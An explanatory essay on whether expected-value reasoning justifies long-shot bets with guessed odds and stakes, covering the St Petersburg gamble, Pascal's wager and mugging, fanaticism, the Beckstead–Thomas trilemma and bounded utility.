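# Can expected value justify large speculative benefits when both the odds and the stakes are guesses?

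## What expected value is and where it runs into trouble

The expected value of an uncertain option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. It is a basic tool of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and insurers, investors, governments and charities use it to compare options.

Because expected value multiplies the size of a benefit by its probability, a large enough benefit can make up for almost any odds. Few people object to this when both numbers come from good records, but many more do when a project offers a remote chance of saving billions of lives and both the chance and the billions are guesses. Philosophers disagree about whether the calculation still justifies choosing such a project. Some think the problem is how people value outcomes, others think it is how they assign probabilities, and some deny that there is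 a problem.

### Probability, value and utility

Probability here means degree of belief, or how confident a person is that something will happen, from 0 (certain it won't) to 1 (certain it will). Someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.25 should regard 25 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. A degree of belief can rest on long records, as with rain, but people can also have one about an event that has never happened. Without such beliefs, nobody could apply expected value to speculative projects.

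In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson give the simple example of a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The expected value of taking the bet is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and the expected value of declining is 0, so the bet is worth taking. No single toss pays $4.50, but the average winnings over thousands of tosses will come close to it. The online essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* counts this long-run success among the main attractions of the method. The attraction is weaker for long shots, because someone who faces a one-in-a-trillion chance would need about a trillion such bets to expect a single win.

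Expected utility is the same sum taken over utility, which need not rise in proportion to value. The two measures can therefore favor different choices. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli described a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket that will yield either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats, so by that measure he should not sell it for 9,000. Bernoulli thought he would be wise to sell at that price, and that a rich man would be wise to buy.

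Bernoulli proposed that the utility of an extra ducat is inversely proportional to the number of ducats a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. Suppose the poor man owns 100 ducats. If he keeps the ticket, he will end up with either 100 or 20,100 ducats, and the average utility of those two fortunes equals the utility of a sure √(100 × 20,100), or about 1,418 ducats. If he sells, he will have 9,100, so selling has a much higher expected utility despite its lower expected value. By the same formula, an owner with more than 40,500 ducats should keep the ticket.

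That reasoning is about money, which is worth less to a person who already has plenty. But most of the dispute over long shots is about saving lives, and the thousandth person rescued has as much to lose as the first. So it is not obvious that the utility of saving lives should flatten out in the same way.

Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how to choose the best means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't readily be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Three old puzzles show why very large values cause so much difficulty.

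### The St Petersburg gamble, Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Nicolas Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, posed the first version of the St Petersburg gamble in a letter of 1713, which appears in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In the modern version a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first flip pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on, with the prize doubling each time. The expected value is

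(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Every possible prize is finite, yet the sum grows without limit. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore pay any finite price for one play, despite a three-in-four chance of winning no more than $4. In 1728 the Geneva mathematician Gabriel Cramer wrote to Nicolas that no person of good sense would give even 20 coins to play a version with half these prizes. The game's expected value is infinite only because it includes prizes that almost nobody will ever win. If the bank never pays out more than 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, its expected value is $41.

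Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli both replied that money has diminishing utility, which is enough to resolve the original game. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that the modern game awards its prizes in units of utility, so the expected utility is infinite again. Doubting that the bank will honour the offer doesn't help either, because any chance above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity.

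In Pascal's wager, proposed by the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, the prize itself is infinite. If God exists, a person who wagers for God gains infinite utility, while every other outcome has finite utility. Let p be the probability that God exists. For any p above zero, p × ∞ = ∞, so wagering for God has infinite expected utility, which exceeds the finite expected utility of the alternative. By this reasoning, one should wager for God, however unlikely God's existence seems.

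Hájek and Jackson examine how an infinite prize undermines Pascal's Wager by making the odds irrelevant. If someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only on heads, the expected utility is ½ × ∞, which is still infinite. It is also infinite for someone who wagers only if a particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. These plans have the same expected utility as wagering outright, so the argument gives no reason to prefer wagering outright. A finite reward avoids this problem. The argument might reach only a finite number of people, so among those who give God's existence a positive probability, someone gives the lowest. A finite reward large enough to justify wagering for that person is large enough for the rest, so the reward doesn't need to be infinite.

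Pascal's mugging is a variant of this finite version in which a stranger chooses the reward. The name comes from a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are shorthand for repeated exponentiation, and each added arrow makes the number vastly larger. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it.

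The example uses a number like 3↑↑↑↑3 because it is enormous but takes very little describing. A prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. On a common formalisation of Occam's razor, the longer the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis, the lower its prior. The stranger can therefore raise the stakes enormously while the prior falls only slightly. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that would do this calculation and act on the result, where a person would dismiss the stranger. He wrote, "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars", though he had no solution to the problem.

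*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue, with a promise in place of the threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to use magic to give Pascal extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸). The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days, minus the one Pascal gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

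Pascal gave a better defence a few lines earlier, when the mugger offered 2,000 times the contents of the wallet in cash. He answered that he would trust so large a promise much less than a small one. He loses because he then states a single probability for any promise, and the mugger picks the size afterwards. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also identifies this as the error. Yudkowsky's version suggests, however, that honest odds need not always fall as fast as promises grow.

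### Known odds and deep uncertainty

Everyone knows the odds in the St Petersburg gamble, but in the mugging Pascal makes them up on the spot. Expected value treats known and made-up odds the same way. *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, an unpublished draft by the philosopher Patrick Kaczmarek, gives two cases that show how odd this can seem. In one, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and offers, for some pocket change, to release it if snow falls in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. In the other, a shifty man offers, for the same change, to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have equal expected value, but he would accept the warlord's and back away from the other man.

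Weather records bear on the chance of snow in Los Angeles. Nothing comparable bears on the spell. So it helps to separate three situations that expected value runs together:

- Known odds: the design of a device, such as a coin or a roulette wheel, or a long run of similar cases fixes the probabilities within narrow limits.
- Unknown odds with a known benefit: for example, an untried vaccine against a disease that kills 50,000 people a year. Doctors can count the deaths that it would prevent if it worked, but have little to go on in judging whether it will.
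- Unknown odds with an unknown benefit: for example, research meant to lower the risk of human extinction. Nobody knows how far the research would lower the risk, and the number of lives at stake depends on how long humanity would otherwise last and whether it would ever spread beyond Earth.

Deep uncertainty means that the evidence does not settle which probabilities, or which range of outcomes, to use. For the untried vaccine, the probabilities are unsettled. For the extinction research, both the probabilities and the range of outcomes are. The mugging is unusual because the benefit has an exact figure, but that figure comes from the mugger, who stands to gain if it is believed.

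### A long shot in numbers

Discussions of the problem usually compare a safe bet, which has a certain but modest benefit, with a long shot, which has a tiny chance of an enormous one. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) begins with a donor who can either spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria with certainty or give it to a cause with a tiny chance of doing vastly more good. The example below is similar, except that both the odds and the benefit are guesses.

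The safe bet saves 1 life. The long shot has a probability of success between 10⁻¹² (one in a trillion) and 10⁻⁴ (one in ten thousand). If it succeeds, it saves between 10⁶ (a million) and 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) lives, nearly all of them in the future. By assumption, the evidence doesn't narrow either range. Multiplying the two lowest figures gives 10⁻⁶ expected lives saved, a millionth of what the safe bet saves, while multiplying the two highest gives 10¹⁰, ten billion times what it saves.

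One way to get a single answer is to take the middle of each range. Because the ranges cover so many powers of ten, the natural middle is the one on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold step has the same length. That gives a probability of 10⁻⁸ and a benefit of 10¹⁰ lives, so the long shot's expected value is 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁰ = 100 lives, a hundred times that of the alternative.

Expected value uses the average, though, not the middle of the range. Suppose a person spreads belief evenly over the logarithmic range, so that each of the eight tenfold steps in the probability range gets one eighth. Within a step, the average value is about 0.39 times the upper end. The top step, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, therefore contributes 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 8, or 4.9 × 10⁻⁶. Each lower step contributes a tenth as much as the one above it, so the total is about 5.4 × 10⁻⁶. (The general formula for the average over a range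 from a to b is (b − a) ÷ ln(b/a), where ln is the natural logarithm.) The same calculation for the number of lives gives 5.4 × 10¹². If the two guesses are independent, the expected number of lives saved is the product of these averages, about thirty million.

| Assumption | Probability | Lives if it succeeds | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest figures | 10⁻¹² | 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Logarithmic midpoints | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 100 |
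| Even spread over both ranges | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10⁷ |
| Even spread, top probability cut to 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.4 × 10¹² | 3.4 × 10⁶ |
| Even spread, bottom probability raised to 10⁻¹¹ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10¹² | 3.4 × 10⁷ |
| Highest figures | 10⁻⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁰ |

The top step supplies 90% of each average, so lowering the top of either range tenfold divides the answer by about nine, while raising the bottom tenfold adds only about 14%. The answer therefore depends largely on the most optimistic end of the range, which evidence usually constrains least.

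The assumption that the odds and the benefits are independent matters just as much. Suppose instead that the odds fell in exact proportion as the benefits grew. Every combination, from 10⁻⁴ × 10⁶ to 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁴, would then multiply to 100, so the expected number of lives would be 100. Assuming independence makes the answer about 300,000 times larger.

### Why uncertainty alone is no reason for caution

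Uncertainty about the odds doesn't count against a long shot for someone with precise beliefs, meaning someone who can put a definite weight on each candidate probability. If that person gives equal weight to odds of 1 in 1,000 and odds of 1 in a million, their overall degree of belief in success is half of one plus half of the other, or about 1 in 2,000. This supports the same bets as a lottery with known odds of 1 in 2,000. It is about half the higher guess and about 500 times the lower one.

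The long shot works the same way. The uncertainty about its chances spans eight powers of ten, but the average chance is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 184,000. If the size of the benefit does not depend on the odds, only that average matters, and the long shot has the same expected value as a machine that delivers the same benefit with exactly that chance. Ignorance can be a good reason to find out more before choosing, if that takes little time or money, but it does not lower the expected value of a choice that has to be made now.

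The person who takes the long shot has a more than 99.999% chance of saving nobody, while someone the safe bet would have saved dies. Anyone who thinks this is the wrong choice has to find fault with the weights, the scale of value, or the rule of multiplying and adding, rather than merely the uncertainty of the odds. Jacob Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, compares decision theories to classical mechanics, which works well for objects of moderate size at moderate speeds but falters at the extremes. There are six main views on what, if anything, has gone wrong here.

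- Expected value still holds however small the odds, and this commits its followers to fanaticism, the thesis that any sure benefit is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough finite one; Wilkinson argues that denying it leads to worse problems.
- Utility has an upper limit, so beyond some point a bigger promise can no longer make up for worse odds.
- Very small probabilities should count as zero, as Nicolas Bernoulli was already suggesting in 1714.
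- Speculative estimates are usually too high, so a careful person marks them down towards a sober prior before multiplying anything.
- The evidence supports only a range of probabilities, and there are no precise numbers to multiply.
- Reason permits several attitudes to long shots and rules out only the most sweeping ones, which is the position of Christian Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*.

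## The view that expected value should be followed however small the odds

Someone who maximises expected value takes a long shot whenever its benefit is larger than the sure benefit divided by the long shot's probability of success. If the sure option saves one life and the long shot has one chance in a trillion, the long shot must save more than a trillion lives. If it has one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰), it must save more than a googol lives. Nothing obvious limits how many lives an outcome could contain, so a large enough benefit is always possible.

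Fanaticism is the general form of this conclusion. Wilkinson defines it as the claim that for every sure benefit v and every probability p above zero, there is some finite benefit V such that a chance p of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v. How large V must be can depend on v and p, so a person can accept fanaticism and still turn down a particular long shot because its prize is too small.

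The thesis has a counterpart for losses, which holds that a sure loss is better than a tiny chance of a large enough one. Many people find this version easier to accept, and a mild form of it is common sense. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, describes a woman who skips her mother's birthday party because she has a cough. The cough is almost certainly from an allergy, but it might be COVID-19, and her grandfather will be at the party.

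Fanaticism is a much weaker claim than the rule of maximising expected value, which fixes exactly how large V has to be. An argument for fanaticism therefore need not assume the rule, but Wilkinson complains that its adherents rarely offer one that doesn't. They need such an argument because fanaticism is hard to believe. Tarsney imagines a choice between a guarantee of hundreds of millions of years of peace and prosperity and a gamble with one chance in a googol of something even better. If the gamble fails, all life on Earth dies at once. A fanatic has to take the gamble if the better outcome is good enough.

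Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. He cites experiments in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. People evidently round small chances down to zero when they shouldn't, which is some reason to distrust their reluctance to take the gamble. But it is only a weak reason to take it, and the case for fanaticism depends on the arguments that follow.

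### The devil's deals

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a person on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The person accepts, and the devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99.

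| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 1 in 2 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like a bargain, yet after 50,000 of them the person has given up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking uncertain options must have at least one of three unattractive features:

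- Recklessness, their name for what is very nearly fanaticism.
- Timidity: at some point, no finite increase in a benefit can make up for a slight drop in its probability, however strictly one defines "slight".
- Non-transitivity: some option A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

To see why, suppose that a theory is not timid. Then for some small cut in probability, say 0.1%, a large enough increase in the benefit can always make up for the cut. Take any benefit x and any target probability p. Some benefit y₁ is large enough that a 0.999 chance of it is better than getting x for certain. Some y₂ is large enough that a 0.999² chance of it is better than a 0.999 chance of y₁, and so on. Since 0.999ⁿ eventually falls below any positive number, a finite chain of steps reaches p. For a probability of one in a hundred million, it takes 18,412 steps, the last a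 little smaller than the others. If the theory is transitive, the gamble at the end of the chain is better than getting x for certain. Since x and p could be anything, the theory is reckless.

Few philosophers want to give up transitivity, so the realistic choice is between recklessness and timidity. A timid person might say that a slight drop in the chance of an enormous benefit is itself a great loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a series of changes that each risk only one life. A machine saves 1,000 people if someone draws the golden ticket in a raffle, which has a probability of 0.1. An engineer could change it so that a winning draw saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. A further change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people with probability 0.099 and otherwise nobody. Anyone who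 prefers the original machine has to reject at least one of the changes, although each multiplies the number saved by ten in 99 out of 100 winning draws and saves only one fewer person in the other.

Wilkinson grants that opponents may not mind rejecting one link in a chain like the devil's, but he adds a dilemma about scale. It seems natural that multiplying all the benefits in two options by the same number should not change which option is better. Suppose this is right, and that no benefit at odds of one in a million is better than saving one life for certain. Then no benefit at those odds is better than a billionth as much good for certain. At high enough odds, though, a large enough benefit does beat a sure one. So there must be a dividing line just above which a large enough benefit can beat any sure one, however large, and just below which no benefit can beat even the tiniest sure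 one. Opponents who find such a jump absurd have to accept that multiplying all the benefits by the same number can change which option is better.

They may not mind that scale matters. With money, it matters for ordinary reasons. Bernoulli's poor man should sell his ticket for 9,000 ducats, but by the same logarithmic formula he should keep it if the prize and the price were both ten thousand times smaller. It is harder to explain why scale should matter when the benefits are lives.

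### The argument from individuals' chances

Tarsney finds a different argument for fanaticism the most compelling, although it does not ultimately persuade him. It starts from the idea that individuals are what matter. If two options give every possible person the same chances of every kind of life, including the same chance of never existing, then neither option is better for anybody, so they seem equally good. This can be called the equal-chances principle.

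The argument needs three more premises. The first is transitivity. The second is that an option is better than a rival if each of its possible outcomes is better than each of the rival's. The third is that adding enough happy people to an outcome can make it better than any given alternative. Let n be enough happy people to make an outcome better than the safe bet, and consider four groups of n people each and four equally likely states of the world.

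| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | Group A exists | Group B exists | Group C exists | Group D exists |
| Concentrated | All four groups exist | None exists | None exists | None exists |

The spread-out option adds n happy people whatever happens, so it is better than the safe bet. Under both the spread-out and the concentrated option, each person in the four groups has a one-in-four chance of existing, with the same happy life if they do. By the equal-chances principle, these two options are equally good. The concentrated option, a one-in-four chance of adding 4n happy people, is therefore also better than the safe bet. The same steps work for any number of states and groups. With a trillion of each, they show that a one-in-a-trillion chance of adding a trillion times n happy people is better than the safe bet.

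Some philosophers would reject the premise about adding people, because they think populations of different sizes can't be compared, or that no number of happy lives outweighs certain kinds of suffering. Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* avoids that dispute with a case in which everyone already exists. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four people on a large one. The captain of the only rescue boat would certainly reach the small island but has a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one.

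Suppose the captain doesn't know who is where, and each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Heading there gives everyone a 1/5 chance of rescue, or 3/15. Heading for the large island gives everyone a chance of 4/5 × 1/3, or 4/15, which is better for all of them. Since it should not matter which people survive, the large island is still the better choice when the captain does know. The same reasoning leads to the general rule of maximising expected lives saved. If the small island has n people, the large one has m, and the chance of reaching the large one is p, the captain should try for the large island whenever p × m is greater than n.

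This version assumes only that each person in danger prefers a higher chance of survival to a lower one. They don't have to prefer a long shot at a bigger prize, so even someone who ignores tiny probabilities in their own life could agree. But the argument covers only rescues. If humanity dies out, most of the people who would have lived in the future will never exist, so a case for preventing extinction still needs the disputed premise.

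Tarsney rejects the equal-chances principle for two reasons. First, comparing a person's chances under two options requires identifying that person across possible worlds, and he doubts that this identification is more than a convenient human invention. His doubt is more plausible for people who may never exist than for five islanders who are alive today. His second reason is a case he calls the Great Escape.

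In one thought experiment, a black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years. A small crew could escape to another star, but there are resources to build only one of two spacecraft drives. Each drive works only if a different theory of physics is true, and the two theories are equally likely. Theory 1 also implies that the universe is vast and almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, which humans could never reach. If Theory 2 is true, the universe is small and humans are almost certainly alone.

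| Choice | Theory 1 is true | Theory 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Build drive 1 | Humanity survives, along with others | No intelligent life remains |
| Build drive 2 | Humanity dies out, others live on | Humanity survives alone |

Each individual has the same chances either way, so the drives are equally good under the equal-chances principle. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer drive 2, even if it required a small extra tax on everyone, because intelligent life would then almost certainly continue somewhere. People who agree with him care whether the world as a whole reaches some threshold of value. That concern also makes long shots unattractive, because they leave the world very likely to miss that threshold.

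The case is strong but not decisive. Someone who thinks value simply adds up will reply that humanity's survival adds as much to a crowded universe as to an empty one. They can also point out that Tarsney's preference makes the choice of which engine to build depend on civilisations nobody will ever meet.

### The argument from distant events

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson thinks it absurd for a choice to depend on distant events that it cannot affect. The title refers to an old objection to the theory that the best world is the one with the highest average welfare. If that theory were true, a couple deciding whether having a child would make the world better would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that opponents of fanaticism also need to know facts of this kind.

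Beckstead and Thomas give the simplest version. Options X and Y might each create happy lives in our galaxy, and other lives might exist in a distant galaxy regardless of the choice. Suppose the probability p is a trillion times q, and N is a trillion times n.

| | With probability p | With probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives that X creates | N | 0 | 0 |
| Lives that Y creates | 0 | n | 0 |
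| Lives in the distant galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| Total with X | n + N | 0 | 0 |
| Total with Y | n | n | 0 |

X is plainly better than Y, since it offers a trillion times the chance of a trillion times as many lives. But when the distant lives are included in the totals, X gives a chance p of a vast population, while Y gives a very slightly higher chance, p + q, of a much smaller one. Timid theories sometimes reject this kind of trade, so for some numbers like these they imply that X is not better, even though they imply that it is better without the distant lives. The distant lives could equally be those of people who lived in Egypt thousands of years ago.

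The trilemma implies that everyone who rejects fanaticism and keeps transitivity has a timid theory, and so faces some case of this kind. Someone persuaded by the Great Escape already accepts that distant lives can matter, but might still be reluctant to let those lives cancel an advantage of a trillion times a trillion.

### Contradictions in infinite cases

The argument from distant events relies on separability, the principle that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. Russell proves that separability is incompatible with another very plausible principle, stochastic dominance. This principle says that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels.

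Russell's proof uses three lotteries, with happy lives as prizes. Lottery W is the St Petersburg gamble, with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Lotteries X and Y offer 1, 3, 7 and so on with the same probabilities, so W stochastically dominates both. An extra coin flip determines which prizes from the three lotteries occur together.

| Lottery | Prizes if the extra coin lands heads | Prizes if it lands tails |
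|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8, … | 2, 4, 8, … |
| X | 1, 1, 1, … | 3, 7, 15, … |
| Y | 3, 7, 15, … | 1, 1, 1, … |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16, … | 4, 8, 16, … |

Suppose one lottery is in our galaxy and another is in a distant galaxy. W is better than X here and better than Y there, so by separability, W in both places is better than X here and Y there. But two copies of W together give 4, 8, 16 and so on, the same total as X and Y in every case. Separability and stochastic dominance therefore imply that something is better than itself.

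The equal-chances principle has a similar problem. A simple numerical version of Tarsney's proof uses groups of people of size 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and states with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

| Group | State 1 (½) | State 2 (¼) | State 3 (⅛) | Later states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | good life | bad life | bad life | bad lives |
| 2 people | never exist | good lives | bad lives | bad lives |
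| 4 people | never exist | never exist | good lives | bad lives |
| Good lives minus bad | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each new group has one more person than all the earlier groups combined, so good lives outnumber bad by one in every state. Each person is as likely to have a good life as a bad one. The pair in the second row, for instance, have a ¼ chance of good lives and a ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ¼ chance of bad ones. Swapping good and bad lives throughout the table therefore changes nobody's chances, so the equal-chances principle makes the original and swapped options equally good. Yet the original is certain to add more good lives than bad, and the swapped version is certain to add more bad lives than good.

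Defenders of fanaticism can reply that their arguments don't depend on there being infinitely many possible outcomes. They can say that infinity produces strange results in many subjects, and that if the principles are restricted to finite cases, the contradictions disappear and the arguments still work. But they need a reason for the restriction, because the ideas that distant lives are irrelevant and that only individuals matter have nothing to do with how many outcomes are possible. Russell (2023) calls the situation "unstable" because the general principles count against fanaticism while restricted versions of them support it.

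Wilkinson agrees that a restriction to finite cases would be unsatisfying, because a choice today could then depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game. He instead proposes applying separability only when the distant events are probabilistically independent of the options, meaning that how one turns out gives no information about the other. Russell's lotteries depend on the same coin, so separability doesn't apply and the contradiction no longer arises. The simple argument about the distant galaxy also fails, because the lives there exist in exactly the cases where X succeeds.

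He therefore replaces it. Suppose that the total value of life in ancient Egypt is very uncertain, has a heavy tail, and is independent of what a donor does today. Because the spread is so wide, saving one life for certain barely raises the probability that the world's total value reaches any given level. A tiny chance of a vast benefit can raise that probability more, at every level. When it does, the long shot combined with Egypt's value stochastically dominates the safe bet combined with Egypt's value, and is therefore better. The restricted principle then implies that the long shot is also better when Egypt's value is left out.

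Wilkinson can defend this restriction by noting that, whatever the facts about Egypt turn out to be, the donor faces the same two options with an equal amount added to each. But his two principles lead to nearly all the same judgments as expected value theory, and so rule out almost all aversion to risk about the world's total value. For example, someone who accepts them could not pay extra for drive 2.

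*In defence of fanaticism* makes a related argument using uncertainty about ancient India. Suppose an opponent of fanaticism would prefer the safe bet whatever they learned about the value of life there. While they remain uncertain about it, stochastic dominance can require them to choose the long shot, even though they know that any discovery would make them prefer the safe bet. That looks irrational, but fanatics do something similar. Two independent St Petersburg gambles are equally good, yet whatever finite prize one of them turned out to pay, a fanatic would rather have the other.

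Kowalczyk's premises also conflict when infinitely many people need rescue, and he suggests that "better" has no settled meaning in such cases. He compares it with "as many as". Galileo noticed that the square numbers pair off one to one with the whole numbers, even though only some whole numbers are squares. For finite collections, matching one to one gives the same answers as treating a part as smaller than the whole. For infinite collections the two rules conflict, and the choice of which to keep may be arbitrary. If betterness is similar, fanaticism about finite rescues is true whichever principle we give up for infinite ones.

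The online essay *Why I'm a fanatic* traces the problem to the mathematics, because an infinite gamble can have an average larger than any of its possible results. A commenter replied that the reasons for accepting the principles in finite cases also apply in infinite ones. This seems right about the original principles, and it leaves Wilkinson's version, which rules out nearly all risk aversion, as the best-defended of these arguments. Fanatics also face a money pump that exploits their preference for such a gamble over any prize it could yield.

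### What the view implies for the example

In the running example, the odds at the logarithmic midpoint are 10⁻⁸, so the break-even benefit is 100 million lives. The midpoint benefit is 10 billion lives, so a follower of expected value takes the long shot. Spreading belief evenly over both ranges strengthens the case for it. Someone convinced of the lowest figures would take the safe bet.

Kowalczyk's reasoning helps explain why defenders don't consider the long shot reckless. If all 10 billion and one people were alive and nobody knew which of them the safe bet would save, it would give each person about one chance in 10 billion of being saved. The long shot would give each about one in 100 million, so all of them would want the donor to take it.

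This view is hard to limit to finite benefits, however. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit for certain. Whatever the odds, a chance at some large enough finite prize is better than the sure benefit, and the same chance at an infinite prize is at least as good. Wilkinson's donor faces such a choice, because the speculative cause in his example is research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which might allow blissful lives to continue without end. If the donor gives that outcome any positive probability, funding the research outranks every finite benefit they could secure for certain, as in Pascal's wager.

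All these arguments take the probabilities as given. The devil states his odds and the captain knows the sea, but the proofs don't help a donor decide whether 10⁻⁸ is a sensible figure, let alone whether to believe a mugger. Kowalczyk shows why this matters with an example in which a reliable expert reports that a small donation has one chance in 80 quadrillion of saving 100 quadrillion people, which is 1.25 expected lives. If the expert's margin of error is one in 100 quadrillion, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. Kowalczyk concludes that even a fanatic should be quite unsure whether the donation is better than saving one life for certain. Someone with precise beliefs who considers every value in that range equally likely still expects 1.25 lives and should donate, but only if the expert is as likely to err in one direction as in the other.

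## The view that utility must have an upper limit

Someone can keep the rule of multiplying and adding, and still reject fanaticism, by changing the quantity they multiply. A bounded utility function can rise with every extra benefit, but it never passes a fixed limit. A simple one for a benefit of V lives saved is

u(V) = V ÷ (1 + V/K)

where K is the limit. As long as V is far below K, utility is almost the same as the number of lives. At V = K it is K/2, and however large V becomes, utility never reaches K. A probability p of any benefit whatsoever is therefore worth less than p × K. If K is a billion, even the largest prize at odds of one in a trillion is worth less than a thousandth of a life saved for certain.

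Beckstead and Thomas point out that anyone who ranks options by expected utility can avoid fanaticism only if utility has an upper limit. Without a limit, however small the probability p, some benefit has more than 1/p times the utility of any given sure benefit, so a chance p of getting it has the higher expected utility.

Someone can accept a limit on utility and still believe that the billionth person rescued matters as much as the first. They can hold that the value of lives adds up without end, and use utility to express how much risk they will take in pursuing that value. For example, a person who maximises the expected square root of lives saved would rather save 30 people for certain than take a 50% chance of saving 100, while agreeing that saving 100 is more than three times as good. A bounded function implies even greater caution. Its defenders have to show that a rational person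 must be that cautious, and they have offered several arguments.

### A gamble better than any of its prizes

Diminishing utility resolves the original St Petersburg paradox, but in 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that a new gamble brings the problem back if utility has no upper limit, however slowly it grows. Under Bernoulli's logarithm, a fortune of about $7 has a utility of 2, $55 has a utility of 4, $2,981 has a utility of 8 and $8.9 million has a utility of 16. Suppose a player flips a coin until it lands heads, and ends up with the first of these fortunes if that happens on the first flip, the second if it happens on the second flip, and so on. The gamble's expected utility is (½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + … = ∞.

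The same trick works on any utility function without an upper limit, because prizes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on exist. The trick fails if there is a limit, because no gamble's expected utility can exceed it.

A fanatic who accepts infinite expected utilities must prefer a gamble that has one to every prize the gamble could yield, and Tarsney builds a money pump on that preference. The numbers below are for a fanatic who maximises expected lives saved. The two blue tickets depend on the same coin, while the green ticket depends on another coin that nobody has tossed yet.

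| Ticket | Heads on flip 1 (½) | Heads on flip 2 (¼) | Heads on flip 3 (⅛) | Later flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain blue | 4 lives | 8 lives | 16 lives | keeps doubling |
| Double blue | 8 lives | 16 lives | 32 lives | keeps doubling |
| Green | 2 lives | 4 lives | 8 lives | keeps doubling |

The holder of a double blue ticket may exchange her prize for a green ticket after seeing how the blue coin landed. A fanatic will always do so, because her prize is finite and the green ticket has infinite expected value. If she thinks ahead, she realises that taking the double blue ticket amounts to taking the green one. She therefore chooses the plain blue ticket, which pays twice as much as the green with the same probabilities. However the coin lands, she then saves half as many people as she would have saved by taking the double blue ticket and keeping the prize.

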